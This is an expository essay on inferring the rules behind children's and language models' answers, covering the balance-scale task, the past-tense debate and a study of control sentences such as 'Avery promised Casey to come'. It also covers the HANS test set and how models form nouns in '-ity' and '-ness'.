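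Jansen and van der Maas (2002) had also addressed the problem of deciding on the rules beforehand. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers and tests how many groups the data require. Among 805 participants aged 5 to 19, they found groups that corresponded to rules, though only some children used rules consistently. Such groups are better evidence for the rules than a match with a prepared list, but a researcher still has to work out which rule would produce each group's answers.

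Siegler's training experiments may be the best evidence that children whose answers fit the same rule can process the problems differently. He chose five-year-olds and eight-year-olds whose answers all fitted Rule I and showed them what the scale did on conflict problems. The eight-year-olds often moved on to a better rule, but the five-year-olds did not. When he asked children to reproduce an arrangement from memory, five-year-olds usually remembered how many weights there were but not how far they were from the fulcrum. After he taught them to note distance, they could learn from the conflict problems too. Many of the younger children had apparently not been registering the distances, while the older ones had registered them but not used them in their predictions.

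James McClelland (1989) trained a small neural network on balance-scale problems, and by Siegler's criteria its answers progressed through stages that resembled the first three rules. Philip Quinlan and colleagues (2007) later applied latent class analysis to another kind of network trained on the task. These networks acquired some of the rules seen in people, but also others never seen in people, and did not master multiplying weight by distance. The resemblance was weaker under this more demanding comparison, which used only the networks' answers.

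### "Goed" without a stored rule

The same question led to a much longer dispute over English verbs. Young children often say "went" at first, then sometimes "goed", and eventually only "went". They also add "-ed" to invented verbs, whose past tenses they can't have memorized. Many psychologists took "goed" as evidence that the child had learned the rule "add -ed" and was applying it too widely.

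Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) built a network that made such errors although it stored no rule. The network received the sounds of a verb's stem, coded as overlapping groups of three sounds, and produced the sounds of a past tense. During training, a procedure compared each output with the correct form and slightly adjusted the connections. Training started with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, 334 of them regular. The network got worse at the irregular verbs, producing forms like "goed", and then recovered. It also produced plausible past tenses for many verbs outside its training set. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the rule may be only a description of the language.

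In their long 1988 critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the drop in performance came from the training schedule. Training added many regular verbs at once just before the network started making the errors, and nothing similar happens in the speech that children hear. The network's other mistakes were unlike a child's. For "mail", it produced something like "membled". Because it received only sounds, it couldn't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, although English speakers say "rang" and "wrung".

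Supporters of the network approach responded by building better networks. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman (1993) enlarged their network's vocabulary gradually, and it still made child-like errors. Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach (1991) gave their network information about meaning, which let it distinguish verbs that sound alike. On Pinker's side, Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992) examined the speech of 83 children and found that errors like "goed" made up a median of only about 2.5% of their past tenses of irregular verbs. On their account, children have a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones, and they say "goed" when they fail to recall "went" in time.

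Modern networks resolved several of the original objections, but the debate continued. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell (2018) trained a newer type of network that learned its training verbs almost perfectly and avoided many of the bizarre forms earlier networks had produced. Maria Corkery and colleagues (2019) retrained such networks from different random starting points. The networks' preferences for the past tenses of invented verbs varied considerably from run to run and matched people's ratings less well than the earlier work had suggested.

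The 1986 network produced errors like "goed" without a stored rule, so such errors are not sufficient evidence of one. The network was not explicitly following a rule, but it may have been using one tacitly. If the same connections add "-ed" to all regular verbs, they might qualify as the single mechanism that Davies required. The network also doesn't show that children lack a stored rule, because two systems can make the same error for different reasons. Pinker and Prince were right to focus on the other errors, the training conditions and the verbs that sound alike, because the two accounts made different predictions about them.

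### When the task causes the mistake

A wrong answer may also come from how a researcher asks the question. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, observed that psychologists explained preschoolers' failures differently depending on their theoretical bias. They might call the same child "perception-bound", unable to think symbolically, or lacking concrete operations, the logical abilities that Jean Piaget attributed to older children. Gelman also complained that researchers tended to judge young children by the capacities of older ones, giving both the same task and assuming it tested the ability well.

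Psychologists call the irrelevant difficulties of a task its task demands. For example, a child may misunderstand the question, forget part of it, or fail to hold back a tempting response. Syrett (2022) describes how what children say can misrepresent what they know, so researchers often ask preschoolers to judge whether a sentence suits a situation, or to pick a situation that suits it. The toy-figure method in the control studies also has task demands. In *The Development of Infinitives by Three, Four, and Five Year-Old Children*, Eisenberg gave 27 children acting-out, story-completion, and grammaticality-judgment tasks, and questioned how well acting out measures children's knowledge.

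Language models have a comparable problem. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), comparing easier and harder ways of measuring the same ability. For grammar, the easier method was to check whether the model assigned a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The harder one was to show the model both sentences and ask which was more grammatical. For two kinds of reasoning problem, the easier method was to compare the probabilities of given answers, and the harder one was to have the model write an answer.

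Models generally did better with the easier method, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. The gap's relation to model size was statistically significant for grammar, predicting the last word of a passage, and number puzzles, but not for a set of trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on the number puzzles and word prediction at ten points in its training, and both abilities appeared earlier with the easier method. Hu and Frank used size and training as stand-ins for a model's resources, and explicitly denied that a small language model is a model of a young child.

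The trick questions show why a researcher should look at all the answers before naming a heuristic. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. Small models much preferred unusual answers that were neither correct nor tempting. They also slightly preferred the correct answers to the tempting ones, which could look like more careful reasoning if those were the only two options.

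When a question about a control sentence is too hard, a child or a model might answer with the most recent name it encountered. Its answers could then fit the nearest-noun rule even if it handled "promised" correctly in easier conditions. If the pattern disappears when the researcher asks in a less demanding way, the rule described how the child or model responded to a difficult test and is a poor account of how it interprets control sentences.

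### What a shared error pattern supports

Suppose a language model and a group of six-year-olds are given the sentence "Avery promised Casey to come", and both say that Casey came. A researcher can say that the same rule fits both sets of answers and predict that the match will continue with passives and new verbs. The claim that the model uses the children's rule requires that the children themselves use it, which Maratsos's results with passives made doubtful for the nearest-noun rule. The claim also requires that the model's errors come from the same kind of process as the children's, and the past-tense dispute shows that this can't be assumed.

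Even if models and children develop abilities in the same order, that second step remains open. In *Language acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 small GPT-2-type models and compared them with earlier data on 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". In 46 of the 48 models, the ability to match verbs with their subjects developed in these constructions in the same order. About 8 models would have matched the children's order by chance.

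The researchers then separated sentences in which the subject and a second noun had the same number from those in which they differed. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can get "is" right by matching it to either "cat" or "lady". With relative clauses, the models did no better than chance when the two nouns differed in number. Evanson and colleagues conclude that heuristics explain the models' success on relative clauses. A larger GPT-2 model, trained on far more text, got over 75% of the difficult cases right. The children's data recorded only whether each construction appeared in their speech, so the comparison can't show whether the children relied on a similar heuristic.

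Simulations can still show things that are hard to learn from observing children, because researchers control everything the network learns from. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) asked how a learner could discover that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun, when most sentences fit both rules. They proposed that words that often occur together could reveal the answer. In "the dog on the couch barks", a learner who has often met "dog" with "barks" has a reason to connect those two words and ignore "couch". After many such cases, the learner might pick up the general pattern.

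They trained small transformers on artificial sentences such as "the singer by the dancer sings". All the nouns in a sentence were singular or all were plural, so the training data fitted the subject rule, the nearest-noun rule and the first-noun rule equally well. The researchers varied only how predictable a verb's subject was. If r is a subject's rank among the subjects of a given verb, with 1 for the most common, its probability was proportional to

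1 / r^α

When α is 0, all the permitted subjects are equally common. When α is 1.4, the second most common subject appears about 38% as often as the most common, and when α is 3, it appears an eighth as often.

With low values of α, the networks failed on new sentences whose nouns differed in number. With high values, they failed on unfamiliar pairs of subject and verb, apparently because they had learned specific pairs. Near 1.4, they got almost everything right, including sentences that combined both difficulties. So networks with the same design, trained on sentences that fitted all three rules, generalized differently because of word statistics that are not part of any of the rules.

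Hobbs and McCoy also analyzed 4.7 million utterances that adults had addressed to children up to the age of eight. The best-fitting value of α was 1.43, close to the networks' best value. They draw no strong conclusions from the match, because their sentences were much simpler than real speech and children also hear tone of voice and see what people are talking about. Children also make more agreement errors than the favorable statistics would suggest. In their view, such simulations can provide evidence about which learning strategies could work, but not about whether children use them.

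## Language models tested on control sentences

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme expected language models to make the same mistakes as children. English text contains far more sentences like "Avery told Casey to come" than like "Avery promised Casey to come", and in the active sentence with "told", the noun nearest "to come" correctly identifies who should come. A model trained on text might therefore do well with "told" and wrongly treat "promised" the same way. But half of the eight models they tested did the reverse, handling "promised" better than "told".

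Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme published these results in December 2022. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the scores don't show how current systems perform. The study is still a useful worked example because it included the passive sentences that distinguish the candidate rules, and the researchers limited their conclusions.

### Models and sentences

Six of the models were autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. They were OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci, with 175 billion parameters; three open models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, which the paper groups as GPT-Neo; and AI21 Labs' Jurassic Large and Jurassic Jumbo, with 7.5 and 178 billion. The other two were text-to-text models, in which one part of the network processes the whole input and another generates the output. These were a small version of T5, with 220 million parameters and extra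 training on question answering, and T0pp (T0 for short), with 11 billion parameters and extra training on many language tasks recast as questions.

Each prompt contained an instruction, a control sentence, a question such as "Who came, Casey or Avery?" and a cue for the answer. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no solved examples. Psychologists likewise withhold the right answers from participants until the trials are over, since feedback could teach them the task.

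For object control, the researchers used nine verbs, including "told", "urged", "persuaded" and "forced", in both active and passive sentences. For subject control, they used "promised" and "threatened", only in active sentences. They combined each verb with five actions and the 15 possible pairs of six common names. For subject control, this gives the 150 sentences that the paper reports. The paper also reports 1,500 object-control sentences, but nine verbs in two voices would give only 1,350, so the printed list may be missing a verb.

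The researchers ran every pair of names in both orders so that a preference for one name couldn't be mistaken for a rule about position. This doubled the totals to 3,000 and 300. When the instruction also listed the names, they varied the order there too. They then repeated the test with professions, as in "The bartender told the engineer to come", and found similar trends.

The materials have two weaknesses that more sentences of the same kind wouldn't fix. First, all the subject-control results come from only two verbs, and some readers may take one of the sentences, "Avery threatened Casey to come," to mean that Avery used threats to make Casey come, which would make Casey the right answer. Second, the question assumes that someone came. "Forced" and "persuaded" imply that the action happened, but "told" and "promised" don't, so with those verbs the model has to answer as if the question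 were who was supposed to come.

### Turning output into scores

The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in picking each token, to 0. At that setting the program always picks the most probable token, so each prompt produces one answer. Percentages therefore describe how answers vary across sentences, not across repeated attempts at the same sentence.

The researchers let the models write freely because comparing the probabilities of two given names was costly with models they could access only through a company's online service. A script then searched the output for a name, either alone or in a phrase like "The answer is". Some models copied out the whole prompt before answering, so the script removed these copies. If it still found no valid answer, it skipped the sentence instead of counting it as wrong.

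The researchers also compared the probabilities of the two names directly for the models they could run themselves. They could not do this for GPT-3 or either Jurassic model. The trends were similar but less pronounced, and the GPT-Neo models scored higher when they wrote freely.

Both scoring methods start from the same question, so their agreement mainly shows that the script worked, not that asking a question is a good way to find out how a model handles the sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that reading a model's probabilities directly usually gave equal or better results than asking it questions. Results from the two approaches agreed less as the prompt moved further from next-word prediction. This gap resembles the one Hu and Frank found between easier and harder tests. Hu and Levy concluded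 that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical generalization. Their prompts asked about wording, such as which word was most likely to come next, while "Who came?" asks about an event, so their warning applies here only by analogy.

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also tried a long and a short instruction and reported the higher accuracy. That tends to raise scores and make any rule that predicts wrong answers fit the results less well.

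### Three patterns of errors

The models fell into three groups, according to which sentence types they handled better.

| Models | Avery told Casey to come | Casey was told by Avery to come | Avery promised Casey to come | Rule with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (all three sizes), Jurassic Jumbo | worse | better | better | first noun |
| T5, T0 | better | better | worse | patient |
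| GPT-3, Jurassic Large | better | worse | best | second noun after "told", first noun after "promised" |

The nearest-noun rule, which Carol Chomsky proposed for children, gets only the active "told" sentence right. None of the eight models showed this pattern, but two showed the pattern of the patient rule that Maratsos preferred.

GPT-3 and Jurassic Large don't match any of the simple rules. They did well with active "told" and with "promised", so a rule describing their answers has to mention the verb. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme suggest that after verbs like "told" the answer is the second noun. (A later passage in the paper has "first", which looks like a slip, since that rule would give wrong answers for the active sentences.) The results equally fit a system that interprets "told" and "promised" correctly but misreads the passive. Given "Casey was told by Avery to come", it would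 take Casey as the person who did the telling and answer "Avery", as the second-noun rule predicts. Asking the model "Who was told to come?" would help to decide between the two descriptions, because only the second predicts a wrong answer.

The table shows only which scores were higher and lower, so the match with the first-noun rule is much weaker than it may appear. The rule predicts a score near zero on active "told" sentences. GPT-3 scored 78% on active object control, 29 points more than Jurassic Jumbo, so Jumbo scored about 49%, which is what guessing would give. A system that knew the right answers to the passive and "promised" sentences but guessed on the active "told" sentences would fall in the same group. For Jumbo, "take the first noun" describes the direction of the errors but predicts individual answers poorly.

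The two Jurassic models came from the same company but ended up in different groups. So did GPT-3 and Jumbo, which were about the same size and had similar designs. Within the GPT-Neo series, the largest model did better than the two smaller ones on every sentence type, but Jumbo did worse on active object control than the much smaller Jurassic Large. The researchers couldn't say what caused these differences, partly because OpenAI and AI21 had not released the details of their training data.

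### The opposite mistake from children

The GPT-Neo models and Jumbo did better with "promised" than with "told", but the children in the earlier studies had trouble with "promised". To check whether the models' training text could explain this, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme searched the first million sentences of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They found 10,435 sentences that matched their object-control templates and 209 that matched their subject-control templates, or about 50 to 1. A model that copied the more common pattern would get "told" right and "promised" wrong.

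The ratio is only a rough guide to what these models had seen. The search covered only the verbs in the experiment, nine of one type and two of the other. T5 learned from C4, but the GPT-Neo models learned from another collection, The Pile. The search also left out verbs like "expected", which would make the imbalance larger. They form sentences that look the same ("Avery expected Casey to come"), and the second noun also performs the action. The Pile seems unlikely to differ enough from C4 to reverse a ratio of 50 to 1, so the result remains surprising.

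It becomes more puzzling next to a study of GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. In *Can language models capture syntactic associations without surface cues?*, Lee and Schuster measured word probabilities instead of asking the model questions. They compared the probability of "himself" across three versions of sentences such as "The lawyer promised the artists to make fun of himself", where "himself" has to mean the lawyer. One version had both nouns singular, one had only the correct noun singular, and an ungrammatical one had only the wrong noun singular. The model got an item right if "himself" was least probable in the ungrammatical version, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

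The small version of GPT-2 was right 100% of the time with "persuade", "tell" and "force", and the largest version was right 97% of the time. With "promise", "offer" and "guarantee", they were right 4% and 23% of the time. Both were always right when the sentence had no second noun, as in "The lawyer promised to make fun of himself", so they could connect "himself" with a singular noun. GPT-2 thus made the same mistake that children make, while GPT-Neo made the opposite mistake.

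The models, their training text and the tests all differed. A question that offers two names may favor whichever name the prompt introduced first, whatever the sentence means. T5 and T0, the two models that handled active and passive object control well, had special training in answering questions, which may be relevant. To check, researchers could give GPT-Neo a text in which grammar doesn't settle the answer, such as "Avery met Casey, and one of them came", and ask who came. If it mostly answered "Avery", the first-noun pattern would have little to do with control. Running Lee and Schuster's test on GPT-Neo would also help.

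### Adding questions about who told whom

In their second experiment, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme put two questions with their answers before the real one. For "Avery told Casey to come", the added answers identified Casey as the one told to come and Avery as the one who told someone to come, but didn't state who came. They wanted to make the agent and the patient more prominent and see whether the models' answers changed as each group's rule would suggest. They left out T5 because its training required a fixed prompt format.

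For the GPT-Neo models and Jumbo, the researchers expected the additions to weaken the first-noun pattern, lowering scores on the passive and "promised" sentences, where the pattern gives the right answer, and raising them on the active "told" sentences, where it fails. They expected little change for T0, since its answers already fitted a rule about patients. For GPT-3 and Jurassic Large, they expected scores to rise on the passive sentences and fall on the active object control sentences.

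| Models | Active object control | Passive object control | Subject control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (all three sizes) | rose | fell | fell |
| Jurassic Jumbo | rose | fell | fell by 7 points (not significant) |
| T0 | fell by 20 points | fell | no significant change |
| GPT-3 | rose from 78% to 99% | fell to 0, with empty answers | rose by 15 points |
| Jurassic Large | fell slightly | fell | rose by 9 points |

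The predictions for the GPT-Neo models and Jumbo were correct, which is the study's best evidence that the first-noun description captures something about these models. Part of the pattern could also arise if the extra text merely disrupted the answers and pushed every score toward 50%. But that would not explain Jumbo's scores on active sentences, which started at about 49% and rose significantly.

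It is less clear what the models moved toward. A model that paid more attention to who was told should still do well on "Casey was told by Avery to come", because Casey is both the person told and the right answer. But scores on the passive fell, even though the added text stated that Casey was told. These models' answers only shifted from the first noun toward the second, so the models could have replaced one positional pattern with a weaker version of another. A comparison prompt with two solved questions about something else would help to show whether the information about roles made any difference.

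T0's result was described as roughly in line with the prediction, because a 20-point drop is small compared with GPT-3's drop on the passive. That standard is generous, because 20 points is a large change for a model whose answers were supposed to stay the same, and GPT-3's drop was of a different kind.

The results for GPT-3 and Jurassic Large mostly went in the wrong direction. GPT-3 answered with the second noun even more often in active sentences, and neither model improved on the passive. GPT-3's passive score of 0 is better read as missing data, because the model produced only the token that marks the end of a text and gave no name to score. The 0 matches the second-noun rule, which predicts the wrong answer every time, but an empty answer fits none of the rules. By the paper's own method, the script should have skipped these sentences and left no score.

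The paper reports the reason for these percentages, but a reader who saw only the chart could easily conclude that GPT-3 had begun to answer "Avery" every time.

### Volition and change of state

The third experiment tested the patient rule indirectly. If T0 and T5 picked out patients in control sentences, they might also be good at recognizing what makes someone an agent or a patient in other sentences. Asking a model directly for the "agent" could fail just because such technical labels are rare in ordinary text, so Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme asked about the typical properties of agents and patients instead. They drew on the linguist David Dowty, who proposed in 1991 that these properties define the two roles and that both are matters of degree. Agents tend to act on purpose, and patients tend to undergo a change.

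The test used sentences from an existing dataset in which people had rated properties such as volition and change of state on a scale from -3 to 3. It included only sentences with clear ratings and fewer than 35 tokens, and it balanced "yes" and "no" answers so that guessing would score 50%. This left 168 questions about volition and 118 about change of state. For example, one sentence described a flood in New Orleans, and the models had to say whether the city underwent a change of state. The models received zero to three solved examples before answering.

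Only four results were significantly better than guessing:

| Property | Model | Solved examples | Accuracy | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of state | GPT-3 | 1 | 61% | 118 of 118 |
| Volition | GPT-3 | 3 | 77% | 168 of 168 |
| Volition | GPT-J (the largest GPT-Neo model) | 0 | 69% | 111 of 168 |
| Volition | T0 | 0 | 60% | 168 of 168 |

T0 was predicted to do best, but it had the lowest of the three volition scores. GPT-3 and GPT-J scored higher, though their answers to control sentences were consistent with rules about position. The prediction also covered T5, which the researchers could use only in the first experiment.

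GPT-J gave no usable answer to a third of its questions, and its accuracy would be about 46% if those counted as wrong. Each score is also the better of the results from two wordings of the question, so the scores near 60% are weak. Even GPT-3's 77% is little evidence of how well it handles control sentences, because judging whether someone in a news report acted on purpose takes knowledge of the world. A model could be bad at that and still correctly track who told whom. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme acknowledge that the tasks are separate.

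They conclude that some models contain information about semantic roles but "may not recruit that information" when answering control questions. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, later found compatible evidence in four other models. They compared the models' internal representations of sentences with people's judgments of how similar the sentences were. Unlike people's judgments, the overall similarity of the models' representations depended on syntax and not on whether the same participants were agent and patient. Some attention heads, components that pass information between words, did robustly capture who did what to whom, but this information influenced the models' representations less than it influenced people's judgments. These results make the 2022 suggestion more plausible in general but do not confirm it for GPT-3 or GPT-J.

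### What the disclaimer covers

In the limitations section, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme write that they have tried to separate their results from "any anthropomorphic claims that the models might be actively 'following'" a heuristic. They claim that associations learned in training "lead to outputs with patterns that can be described by simple heuristics", and that these heuristics only sometimes resemble those seen in people.

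The second half of that claim, about patterns, is that the outputs fit the rules. The first half is a general causal claim. Whatever a model outputs depends on what it learned in training, so naming "associations" as the cause doesn't imply a mechanism that works like "take the first noun". The disclaimer is harder to interpret because the word "actively" suggests explicit following, and the disclaimer neither asserts nor denies that the model uses the rules tacitly. Leaving that question open seems deliberate, since the paper recommends further work using causal mediation analysis, a way of changing parts of a network's internal activity to find out which parts affect the output.

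Their results give them good reasons not to say that the models follow these rules. Jumbo's 49% on active object control means that even the fit is approximate. The rule for GPT-3 and Jurassic Large described their first set of answers but failed its one test on new material, predicting the wrong answers when text was added to the prompt. This doesn't prove that the models lacked such a mechanism, since the extra text could have interfered with it. The researchers also report that all the models were sensitive to the format of the prompt, so a rule that fits under one wording may reflect that wording as much as the model.

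Some of the paper's wording is stronger than its disclaimer allows. The conclusion describes the models as in many cases "predictably sensitive to semantic role information". The experiment shows that they were sensitive in the sense that their answers changed after the researchers added text about roles. But readers will naturally take the phrase to mean that the information about roles caused the change, and the falling passive scores are evidence against that for the GPT-Neo models. "Predictably" is also too strong, because the results for two of the models mostly moved in the opposite direction from the prediction.

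"Recruit" has a similar problem, because it suggests that a model has stored information about agents and patients that it either uses or doesn't. That may be true, and the sentence is hedged with "may", but the study compared outputs on two tasks and didn't look inside any model. It would be closer to the data to say that success in judging volition did not go together with answers that fitted the patient rule.

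The explanation of the second experiment contains a smaller slip, where the researchers suggest that added questions may change "the models' associations". Those associations are in the network's weights, which stay the same while it reads a prompt, so the added questions changed only the input. The researchers note elsewhere that this setup trains no parameters, so the slip is one of wording, but it makes the model sound like a child who reconsiders after a hint.

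A careful claim can also change when others cite it. Lu and colleagues, whose 2026 study looks at the internals of models given control sentences, cite the paper as corpus evidence that surface heuristics describe much of how readers should resolve control in natural text. But the paper used a corpus only to count sentences, and its heuristics described models' answers to prompts that the researchers had written.

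Other researchers with similar evidence have been less cautious. Lee and Schuster write that GPT-2 "adopts the strategy" of agreeing with the closest noun. De-Dios-Flores, García-Amboage and Garcia (2023), in *Dependency resolution at the syntax-semantics interface*, tested Spanish models that fill in a missing word, using sentences like "María promised Manuel to be tidier". The Spanish adjective must match María in gender, but the models often preferred the form that matched Manuel. When the two names differed in gender, accuracy on subject control fell far below 50%. Forty native speakers who rated such sentences did about equally well with both kinds of control. The paper concludes that language models "resort to a heuristic based on linear proximity".

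In some respects, this evidence is stronger than the 2022 study's. De-Dios-Flores and colleagues used 24 control verbs, measured word probabilities without asking questions, and found the same pattern with pronouns and in Galician, a related language. But both they and Lee and Schuster used only active control sentences, so neither set of results can distinguish the nearest-noun rule from the patient rule.

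## Testing rival descriptions of the same outputs

Passive sentences can distinguish the nearest-noun rule from the patient rule, and well-chosen test items can likewise distinguish rival descriptions of a model's answers in other tasks.

### Sentences on which a heuristic fails

A well-known example comes from natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right just by assuming that a sentence entails any sentence made up of its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, called this the lexical overlap heuristic. They built a test set, HANS, on which the heuristic is wrong half the time. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor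 paid the judge" but doesn't entail it.

The training data gave reason to expect the heuristic. In MNLI, the dataset used to train the models, 2,158 sentence pairs supported it and only 261 contradicted it. About half of the 261 were pairs like "I don't care" and "I care", which a network could handle with a separate rule about negation.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs. A third of them test lexical overlap, and the rest test two narrower versions of the heuristic. These are the results for lexical overlap:

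| Model | What it receives | Score on MNLI | HANS pairs with entailment | HANS pairs without entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | words without their order | 72% | 99% | 1% |
| ESIM | words in order | 77% | 98% | 1% |
| SPINN | a grammatical tree | 67% | 96% | 2% |
| BERT | words in order, after training on much more text | 84% | 95% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last two columns. The models score near zero, as the heuristic predicts, so it fits them far better than the first-noun rule fitted Jurassic Jumbo. On HANS alone, a system that always answered "entails" would produce the same pattern, because the second sentence never contains a new word. The MNLI scores rule that out, because MNLI has three possible answers and always giving the same one would score only about a third.

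BERT's outputs fit the heuristic less evenly than its average accuracy suggests. BERT got none of the pairs right when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But it was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". The heuristic predicts 0% accuracy on both kinds of pair.

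McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, and BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the additions, the improvement didn't always extend to those types. If the added passives were all cases without entailment, BERT got every passive with entailment wrong, and vice versa. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, giving every passive sentence the label that passives had in training.

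How well a heuristic describes a model's outputs also depends on chance in training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only random details of the training. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%. So "BERT uses lexical overlap" described only particular trained copies, not BERT's design. All these models are long obsolete, and HANS is now mainly of interest as a method.

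### "-ity" or "-ness"

In HANS, one of the rival descriptions is the correct rule, but researchers can also compare accounts of how a system generalizes when a choice in language has no single correct answer. For example, English turns adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-J makes this choice by rule or by analogy with words from its training.

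The researchers generated 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings: -able ("tegornable"), -ish ("friquish"), -ive ("cormasive") and -ous ("momogorous"). Neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occur in The Pile, GPT-J's training text, so GPT-J couldn't have memorized the answers. For each adjective, they used 12 prompts to check which of the two nouns GPT-J gave the higher probability.

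They compared these choices with the predictions of two much simpler models. The rule-based model extracts rules from known words, such as "after '-tive', add '-ity'", and applies the matching rule that has been most accurate. The analogy-based model stores all the known words and picks the ending whose examples have the highest total similarity to the new word. Each model had a "types" version, which counts each known word once, and a "tokens" version, which counts every occurrence and so gives common words more weight.

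Both models learned from the adjectives and nouns in The Pile, not from GPT-J's choices, whereas researchers fit a surrogate model to a language model's own outputs. Any agreement with GPT-J was therefore a successful prediction. The table gives the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each version predicted.

| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
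| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

Every version predicted "-ity" for all the "-able" adjectives and "-ness" for all the "-ish" ones, so their scores on these regular endings had to be identical whatever GPT-J did, and could not show which version described its outputs better. The models agreed on only 54% of the adjectives ending in "-ive" or "-ous".

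The invented word "pepulative" shows how the rival descriptions could differ. The rule-based model chose "-ity" because adjectives in "-tive" usually take it. The analogy model also chose "-ity" when it counted each word once, because 88 nouns formed from known adjectives in "-lative" end in "-ity" and 27 end in "-ness". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in The Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times. When the analogy model counted every occurrence, common words like "manipulativeness" led it to choose "-ness", as GPT-J did.

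The token version of the analogy model predicted GPT-J's choices best on both variable endings, but for "-ive" its 2.6-point lead over the token version of the rule model was not statistically significant. The type version of the analogy model did worst on both endings, behind both rule models. The data therefore favor analogy only when it is combined with word frequency. The token version of the analogy model still got about three choices in ten wrong, compared with five in ten for guessing. Some of those errors may have been unavoidable, because the analogy model made one prediction per adjective and GPT-J's preference could change with the prompt.

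GPT-J might still use rules for regular endings and analogy for the others, much as Marcus and colleagues proposed for children's past tenses. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took real adjectives for which The Pile contains only one of the two nouns and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing one. They argued that if a rule produces the noun, it shouldn't matter how often the noun occurred in training. But for all ten endings, GPT-J's preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. They concluded that GPT-J doesn't use a rule for any of the endings.

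This is good evidence against a system that builds every regular noun by rule and stores none of them, but weaker evidence against one that has a rule and also stores common words, because memory alone could strengthen the preference for those words. The test also can't show how GPT-J arrives at "friquishness", since there is no such noun to remember. With one of the prompts, GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", which is harder to reconcile with a strict rule because no noun of that form was among the training examples.

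Twenty-two native speakers also chose nouns for the invented adjectives. The type version of the analogy model predicted their majority choices best, matching 76% for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J matched 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 only 44% and 40%. So even if people and GPT-J both work by analogy, they seem to count their examples differently.

### A language model as the description

Psychologists can also use a language model as one of the rival descriptions of people's answers. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task in which the learner works out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". The learner sees a set of up to five objects of different sizes, colors and shapes, decides which are wudsy, and then sees the right answers before the next set. The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both" or "the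 only medium-sized object in its set". Steven Piantadosi and colleagues had published people's answers for 112 such rules in 2016.

The best existing models of these answers were Bayesian. They start with logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not", combine them into possible rules, and update the probability of each rule with each new label. Loo and colleagues compared a Bayesian model with Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google with no logical operators built in. Piantadosi's group had fitted their models to people's answers, so Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on such answers too. They then tested it on new lists of objects, comparing the probability it gave to "True" with the proportion of people who called each object wudsy. Gemma accounted for 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, and it fit individual rules significantly better than the Bayesian model did.

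The close match depended on fine-tuning on people's answers, including their mistakes. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on the correct labels instead, it learned the rules better but accounted for only 57.6% of the variance. In an earlier study by Kevin Ellis, GPT-4 without fine-tuning accounted for about 42%.

Fine-tuning changed about 2% of Gemma's parameters, which is still more than 100 million numbers, so Gemma might have learned a separate trick for each rule. To check, the researchers left 20 of the rules out of the fine-tuning, and Gemma matched people's answers on those about as well as on the rest. Fine-tuning didn't help with two further rules about majority and minority colors, which used concepts absent from the original 112 rules. Gemma also failed completely on "same color as another object", a rule that both people and the Bayesian model learned.

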